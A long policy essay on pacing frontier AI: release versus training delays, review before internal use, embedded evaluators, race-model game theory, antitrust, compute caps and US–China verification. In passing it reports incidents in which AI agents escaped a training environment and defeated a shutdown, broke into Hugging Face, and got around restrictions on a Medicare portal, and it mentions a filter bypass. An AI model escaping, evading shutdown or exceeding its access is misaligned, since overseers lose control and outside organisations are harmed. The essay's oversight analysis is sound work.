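The promise also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier and when it has finished training them. The wording doesn't clearly rule out using a copy saved during training to do research before the 14 days begin. Anthropic could remove this doubt by extending the promise to any version of the model.

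### Why release may be the wrong point to delay

A company that holds a model back from customers can usually still use it to write code, design experiments and work on the next model. The company also learns what the model can do before anyone else does. Outsiders can't use or examine the model, and may not know it exists.

This advantage is growing as models get better at research. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's agents could already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He said that AI systems were not independently building better successors, but AI doesn't have to work alone to give a company a lead. Suppose a new model makes its developer's research 20% faster, and the developer keeps the model private for three months. In that time it does what would have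 taken 3.6 months at the old speed, so it gains about 18 days. If it had sold the model from the start, rivals could have had much of the same benefit.

A release delay can therefore increase a company's lead while looking like restraint. It also leaves the public judging AI by less capable models than the company's own staff use. At METR's doubling time, after two months of private use, the internal model's time horizon would be almost one and a half times as long as the public model's. If AI speeds up research further, the gap after two months will be larger.

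Holding a model back also prevents some useful scrutiny. Amazon's researchers were able to find a way past Fable 5's filters within days because Anthropic had released the model. While a company keeps a model private, it learns only about faults that its own staff and invited testers find, and those faults may already affect its internal work.

These arguments are much weaker for misuse than for loss of control or a company gaining too much power. A developer knows who its employees are and can watch how they use a model, while its customers may include criminals in any country. Keeping a model private also costs the company the revenue from selling it. If the worry is that outsiders know too little, the company could publish its test results without releasing the model.

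Limiting a company's internal use of a model, as well as its release, makes more sense than selling every model as soon as staff have it. Immediate sale would give outsiders the same access as staff, but those outsiders would include criminals.

### Review before internal use

One reply to the objection is to require a review before staff start using a model. OpenAI has already tried this with Astra, introducing what Lehane calls "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". It also began monitoring everything Astra's agents did, including their written reasoning. Anthropic took a similar step when it limited staff use of a frontier model while it tested the model further.

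Before staff use a model, reviewers need to know whether it follows instructions when it has access to valuable code, whether it hides what it is doing, and whether the company would notice and be able to stop it. A review before public release is largely about whether filters can stop someone from getting dangerous help. A company can also give staff access gradually, starting with a small team and a limited set of tools. The word "broader" in Lehane's description suggests that OpenAI allowed some internal use before the review.

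A review before internal use burdens a company more than a review before release in one respect, because its own researchers have to work without their best tool. Managers will be under pressure to approve the model, and at present they usually make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and argues for independent verification under national law.

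Current American rules do little about the use of models before release. By the time the federal 30-day review begins, staff may have been using a model for months. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but companies don't need the state's approval first. A law could require companies to give an outside evaluator access to a model before most of their staff get it. That would be harder to organise than a review before release, because companies often change models at this stage and worry about leaks. The evaluator could start with the early copies that are useful in continuous testing.

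Even a strict review before internal deployment would have come too late for the two OpenAI incidents. The July incident happened during a safety test and the September one in a training environment, and neither depended on giving a model to ordinary staff. Preventing them would have required checking each environment before OpenAI ran a model there. This is easier than judging a new model. Specialists could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, make sure the automatic shutdown worked, and confirm that separate agents couldn't communicate. They could do most of this with older models, before the new one was ready.

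For this reason, OpenAI's proposal for documentation before a training run continues is more relevant to the incidents of 2026 than any release date. The proposal would be stronger if someone outside the company checked the documentation.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see when a company puts a model on sale, but they can hardly detect a training pause, because existing products keep working and the company can use its computers for something else. They also can't tell a delay for safety from one caused by late equipment or unfinished research. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's motives in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and that circumstances sometimes force it to act in ways that aren't obvious.

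OpenAI's report on the September escape is fairly credible because it contains embarrassing details, including the failed shutdown. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November, so shareholders could sue if it made a false claim about a major delay. These facts make it less likely that either company invented a pause, but they don't show whether the safety work was any good.

Outsiders may also hear about incidents late, even when their own systems are involved. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but the authorities couldn't check this themselves until September. Lehane has since proposed that the law require prompt written notice when a model breaks into another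 organisation's protected systems during development or testing and accesses or damages their contents.

Embedded evaluators could provide a more regular check. These are outside testers who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In September, Amodei proposed that all frontier companies have them and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to Johnson, Anthropic had begun working with the consulting firm Accenture, METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, by the end of November. Amodei now wants legislation to require the practice.

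With good access, these evaluators could answer several questions about the pauses without deciding whether a model is safe. They could use computer records to find out when pretraining started, or whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. They could check whether the 100 employees moved to safety work and how long they stayed, and whether staff were already using a model widely while the company was telling the public that the model needed more tests. An ordinary evaluator with two weeks of online access to a model can't check any of this.

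METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an encouraging example of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. But METR investigated only after the attack. An evaluator who already had access could inspect the test environment beforehand and tell whether the company repaired it afterwards.

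The arrangement has limits because Anthropic entered into it voluntarily. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to stay has a reason to avoid a public dispute with it. Accenture also sells AI services to businesses, so it may want good relations with AI developers. Anthropic redacted much of METR's October study, which raises the question of what evaluators can publish. Some redactions are reasonable, since the details might help thieves or rivals, but an evaluator should at least be free to report whether the company kept its public promises.

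The training delay will be an early chance to try this. METR or SecureBio could confirm that Anthropic did not start pretraining before January and describe what it had improved by then. They will find it harder to confirm that the company was right to start. Amodei's stated condition is that Anthropic should be "satisfied" with its progress, and an evaluator can't check that unless the company writes down what would satisfy it.

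## The competition objection and proposals to slow everyone together

The most common objection to a delay is that it gives the lead to someone less careful. While Anthropic waits until January to train its next model, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers can keep training theirs. A cautious company might lose customers, staff and influence to a reckless competitor, and the United States might lose its lead to China if it slows down.

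This objection is more serious than the point that a delay stops being useful once followers catch up, because a delay that puts a careless rival in front may leave everyone less safe. Anthropic accepts that this can happen. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing.

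### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the objection mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

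A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill decides the race. When µ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also causes a disaster more often when it wins, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if µ is at least en.

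With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, s is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The table shows the probability of disaster for this and other cases, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Teams | e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
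| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and a bigger role for skill always reduce the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result, because rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and therefore compete less.

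In April, outsiders thought OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but it was weeks behind. If Anthropic also overestimated its lead, that may have made it easier to hold back Mythos Preview.

### A two-company example

A much simpler table is enough to show the decision to delay. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to delay or release a model. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

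| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice: if B delays, A gets 4 by delaying and 3 by releasing, and if B releases, A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by releasing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both companies would rather delay together than release together, but neither wants to delay alone. If A thinks that B will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 1 + 3p to A on average and releasing is worth 2 + p, so A should delay only if p is above one half.

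Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each company then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if neither had released. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the usual argument for racing, but rejects that argument on the grounds that racing raises the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

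The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, each company needs only a reliable way to see that the other is waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, there must also be a penalty for releasing, which with these numbers would be a fine of more than 1.

Fear of a shared disaster may not stop companies from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. The payoff table suggests one reason. If any release lowers both companies' payoffs by an extra D, and B is going to release anyway, A suffers the loss whether or not it waits. But if B might wait, D also gives A a reason not to release first. A then needs less confidence that B will wait, and the threshold falls from one half to 1/(2 + D). With D = 8, A should delay if it sees more than a 10% chance that B will. Fear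 can therefore sustain a joint delay if each side has some reason to expect the other to take part.

### How real competition differs

Safety can also attract business, which the race model leaves out. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect.

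A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. If safety restores a fraction b of the speed it takes away, the teams choose s = µ/((1 − b)en). For the two bitter rivals, b = ½ is enough to raise s from ½ to 1 and eliminate the risk. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its training delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, although one morning's price is weak evidence that investors didn't punish the delay.

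However, customers and recruits can reward only the safety measures they can see, and a locked-down training environment is hard to advertise. Amodei also concedes that being the leader speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to draw them into a race on safety too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

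The model also assumes a single race with a single winner. In 2026 the companies competed again every few weeks, which gave them chances to respond to each other's restraint. This could change if AI that builds better AI turns a small lead into a permanent one. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

Some disasters also hurt one rival more than others, contrary to an assumption that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The July break-in at Hugging Face mostly hurt the victims and OpenAI, and Altman said it had forced his company to pause training. Accidents like this give a company a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is weakest for the largest disasters, where care matters most, because they would hit everyone.

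### Amodei's three steps and the antitrust problem

Amodei's September plan for pacing has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, frontier companies would host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. In the two-company example, evaluators would help reassure a rival, which is more likely to believe an outsider with access than the company's own press release.

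American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A pact among AI companies to stop developing and releasing models would closely resemble an agreement of that kind.

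Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, says the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, other developers pause similar models, and everyone resumes once defined safety thresholds are met. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk is higher, since one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal agreement is riskiest because the notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it.

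Safety may not be an adequate defence. When an engineering association argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might rule differently on AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general to find out.

Officials could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination are legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law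 are not conspiring. A statute would also bind companies that don't want to wait.

He is right to oppose a general exemption for AI companies, because companies that agreed to release models less often could also charge more for their existing ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, themselves write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

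### The November outline

Amodei's second essay proposes such a statute in outline. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use, following a defined procedure.
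- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend this period substantially.
- The law would pace the frontier by stopping models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This is much stricter than Anthropic's June framework, under which a model could go on sale before an evaluator had finished assessing it. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass tougher laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

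Lifland estimates that the waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the same period, would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. They still suggest that a delay's length is a poor measure of its effect, since the 14-day wait slows progress more than the six-week training delay does.

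### Limits on computing power or pauses until safeguards exist

The last part of the outline is the most disputed. Amodei prefers to stop particular models until their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman want something similar, writing that progress past successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

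*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a legal cap on the share of computing power that AI companies use for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In an illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Companies would move computing power above the cap to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

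Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes two main arguments against waiting for safeguards. First, stopping a model only when it is nearly dangerous may be too late, just as a driver heading for a cliff should brake before reaching the edge. Second, nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. The second argument is strong, since OpenAI itself treats complete safety cases as a distant aspiration.

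But Leicht thinks companies could game limits on computing power fairly easily. A company might, for example, label an experiment as safety research when it also makes the model more capable, or learn from data it collects while serving customers. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as researchers find ways to do more with the same chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period keeps working for longer. Leicht would combine limits on resources, safety standards and speed limits in sequence.

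Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting customers' computing power to safety early on reduces this to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The 75% figure is an assumption, and the result depends on safety researchers learning a lot from extra computing power.

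In Gan's model, a company could become safer without falling behind technically, but it would lose sales. Larsen and Dean would do nearly the opposite, raising the customers' share to 51% in their example. If they are right that safety research takes years regardless of its budget, a cap is better used to slow capabilities. Limits on computing power also have an advantage in an agreement between rivals, because competitors can count chips but could argue indefinitely over whether a safety case is convincing.

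### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

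The bill would solve the competition problem between American companies, because all of them would have to stop and none would need to sign an agreement with the others. But it would stop safe work as well as dangerous work, especially if Reason is right about the definitions, and it would not bind anyone in China.

The research pause Lifland wants is closer to the bill than to Amodei's outline. He wants it partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's stance on state laws and liability but also finds the overall approach too optimistic.

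### The argument about China

Most of the industry's leaders welcomed Amodei's September essay. Parekh lists Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, did not agree. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Musk called Amodei "right", but that President Trump refused to consider slowing down because China would catch up. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States is ahead, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way".

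The Chinese government was also hostile, describing the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that malicious competition would serve no one's interests. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and his plan keeps American controls on exporting advanced chips. China therefore has little reason to agree to slow down alongside a country that would still be trying to hold it back.

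The larger the American lead over China, the longer the United States can delay without losing it. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week halt in all American progress would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up between one and four times the whole lead.

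But Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This would probably slow Chinese companies too, though nobody has measured by how much.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a lead measured in months understates the American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and Parrack expects this to matter more as AI does more of the research. A rough calculation supports him. If China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine. If a cap limited American companies to using 15% of theirs for capabilities research, and Chinese companies used 64%, as in the illustrative disclosure, the United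 States would still have 1.35 units for this research against China's 0.64.

But American companies don't pool their chips, so no single company would have all 1.35 units. Parrack considers the possibilities that China would pool its own and that export controls might fail. The China argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against waits of a few weeks before release, which don't stop American companies from training the next model.

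### Who gains from the rules

Dave Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but his main charge is that Amodei has consistently asked for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to run tests that Anthropic already runs. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation from the right, describing Amodei's approach as regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself instead of the public.

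Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors are backed by law and heavy penalties. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he argues, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

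The November outline partly addresses this, since evaluators would have legal backing and companies could not send them away. It doesn't cover pay well enough, and it would help to bar evaluators for a few years from taking jobs at companies they have evaluated.

It is less clear whether the outline as a whole favours Anthropic. Rules that require what Anthropic already does are a greater burden on its rivals, and tighter export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. But the 60-to-90-day wait would most disadvantage whichever company had the best model, and Amodei declined to ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Exempting companies far from the frontier also makes the rules less likely to keep newcomers out. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good one, so legislators can treat Karpf's suspicion as a reason to write the details themselves.

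### Whether rivals slowed down in 2026

The clearest test of the competition objection came in April, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Sixteen days later, OpenAI put GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking, on general sale. OpenAI did limit access to GPT-5.6 in June, but it did so because the government asked.

OpenAI's own pauses brought no obvious response from competitors either. Judging by Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 was on sale by about September 1, during OpenAI's August pause, and neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have halted training when OpenAI did in September. Hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. This could be the first case of one company matching another's delay, unless they meant the September pause, which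 followed an escape at OpenAI itself. Google's Gemini 4 was public by December 3.

Companies have copied each other's safeguards more readily than each other's delays. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies now restrict the internal use of new models in some way. This modestly supports Amodei's Race to the Top, at least for measures that cause little delay.

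Public statements suggest that the companies see themselves in an assurance game. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine OpenAI's speed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also praise joint restraint, since it gains when others wait. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that Altman runs one of the companies that could act on that concern. Nobody has yet offered these companies a lawful, verified joint delay, so their sincerity remains untested.

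### What verification between states would need

An agreement with China would be harder to check than one between American companies, because no court or regulator has authority over both sides. According to Anthropic's essay, as Felstead quotes it, well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

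Outsiders would struggle to see whether a lab had stopped. Instruments abroad can detect a large nuclear explosion, but a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. Each government would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had and where they were. It would also need inspectors or tamper-resistant equipment to tell how operators were using them. Audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would be a good starting point, since an inspector could check how much computing power went to research without reading anyone's code. Even so, both governments would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or trade secrets.

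Inspections would also have to be frequent. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a country that resumed development just after a quarterly inspection could extend its models' time horizons by nearly 80% before the next one. With monthly inspections, the gain would be about 21%. The limits would need regular revision too, because better chips and methods keep making it cheaper to train a given model.

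Neither government is close to such an arrangement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that the president had turned down the idea despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings in an emergency, but each would still have to rely on what the other chose to report.

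## The benefits lost to delay and when waiting is worth its cost

Even if every company and country waited together, people would miss out on some benefits. Doctors, programmers and small firms would keep working with older models. Researchers outside the company couldn't study the new one, and software maintainers without preview access couldn't use it to search their own code for flaws. Most of these losses are small and spread across many people, so they attract far less attention than a break-in.

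The size of the loss depends on what people can use instead. A customer who waits a month for GPT-6.2 Astra still has GPT-6 Astra, and can buy Claude or Gemini. During that month, the customer loses only the new model's advantage over the best one already on sale. That advantage may be trivial for someone drafting letters but large for a laboratory with a problem that only the new model can solve.

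### The jump after a training pause

A pause in training can end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If the pause covers only training, chip makers keep delivering chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and developers can use all of this in their first training run afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the accumulated chips and ideas an overhang. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he warns that it could make progress more explosive than if AI had advanced steadily, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.

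If a pause lasts m months, and chips and methods keep improving at a fraction s of their normal pace, the pause sets the frontier back by roughly m × (1 − s) months. The first model released afterwards then advances by about m × s months of normal progress at once. The table uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Pause in training | Time gained if s is 50% | Jump in time horizon if s is 50% | Jump if s is 100% |
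|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 14% | 30% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 78% | 3.2 times as long |
| 2 years | 1 year | 10 times as long | About 100 times as long |

Two months of ordinary progress lengthen the horizon by about half, so the jump after a six-week pause would be smaller than the usual step from one OpenAI model to the next. The overhang is therefore a poor argument against Anthropic's delay, but a serious one against a two-year halt that stops only training. If s is 100%, such a halt gains no time before the next level of capability, and the step up to that level is very large.

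Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that s is about 94%. A long pause would therefore have to restrict research too, as Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power would. Developers could also restart with a smaller training run and test the result before using everything they had saved up.

### OpenAI's case for releasing models early

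OpenAI's main argument against long delays is that people learn how to make AI safe by using it. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release each model, watch what happens and apply the lessons to the next one. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in one leap. If that were true, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems needed, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, in which case, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

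OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Advocates of a pause also want to give society time to prepare, but they would do so by holding models back, whereas OpenAI would release weaker models early.

There is good evidence that testing alone misses faults. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model had exposed failures its tests had missed, and that it had paused access while it improved the safeguards. But OpenAI found these failures with a small number of monitored users on its own staff. If it had sold the model straight away, the same failures would have occurred on customers' computers. The episode therefore supports staged release much more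 than immediate release to everyone.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in *How we think about safety and alignment*. He said the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Evidence that strong usually appears after the damage is done, so a company that followed this rule would hardly ever delay a release.

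OpenAI's account of the history is also doubtful, because its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's post as calling that degree of caution "disproportionate" to what the systems could apparently do. OpenAI's page now has the milder word "outsized".

OpenAI's argument also depends on progress being smooth, but one dangerous skill can jump ahead even when progress is smooth on average. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so experience with its predecessor would not have prepared anyone for that jump. OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might limit the model to trusted users, run it in a restricted environment, or release only tools the model had built. It gave only trusted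 users access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

### Why waiting has a value of its own

Economists have explained why it can be right to postpone something that looks worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about how badly a project will damage the environment can reduce the net benefit of going ahead, so the best policy usually involves some restriction. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the quasi-option value.

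OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that someone could clear for farming. Farming is worth 100 now and 100 later. The standing forest is worth 20 now, and later has an equal chance of being worth 300, if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material, or 40, if it doesn't.

- Clearing the forest now is worth 100 + 100 = 200.
- Promising to preserve it for ever is worth 20 + 170 = 190 on average.
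- Waiting to find out is worth 20 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 100 = 220, because the owner keeps the forest if it is valuable and clears it if it isn't.

Someone who compared only the first two options would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 20 more than clearing it, and this difference is the quasi-option value. It exists because clearing can't be undone and an owner who waits can still clear the forest later, so it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

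Waiting has quasi-option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo and people learn something in the meantime. Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo, so the case for waiting first is strong. The case is weaker for a hosted model because the company can withdraw it, although withdrawal doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. A delay in which nobody tests the model or prepares for it has no quasi-option value, however dangerous the model may be.

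Waiting can also do permanent damage, as the OECD points out about climate change. A government that postpones emissions cuts until it knows more avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime. The loss is also permanent for a patient who dies before a better medical model arrives.

The quasi-option value is also not always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the rest of the world benefits from a forest. For AI, too, a decent estimate of the benefits and harms would probably improve decisions more than a refined theory of waiting.

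### Whether time or use teaches more

How long to wait depends on how people learn about the danger. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody has adopted the technology, so each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

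A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of disaster × the chance of getting stuck × the loss from being stuck. At first the two technologies are equally good, so there is no gain and no sector should switch. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch first, and the most dangerous sectors last.

In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

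In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly because the distant future counts for so much. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, today. If it grows by 3.8% a year, it is worth 500. The benefits grow in the same way, so a few years' delay takes away only a small part of them, while irreversible damage is catastrophic. This result depends on the strong assumption that the damage keeps growing forever and nobody finds a remedy. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and note that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

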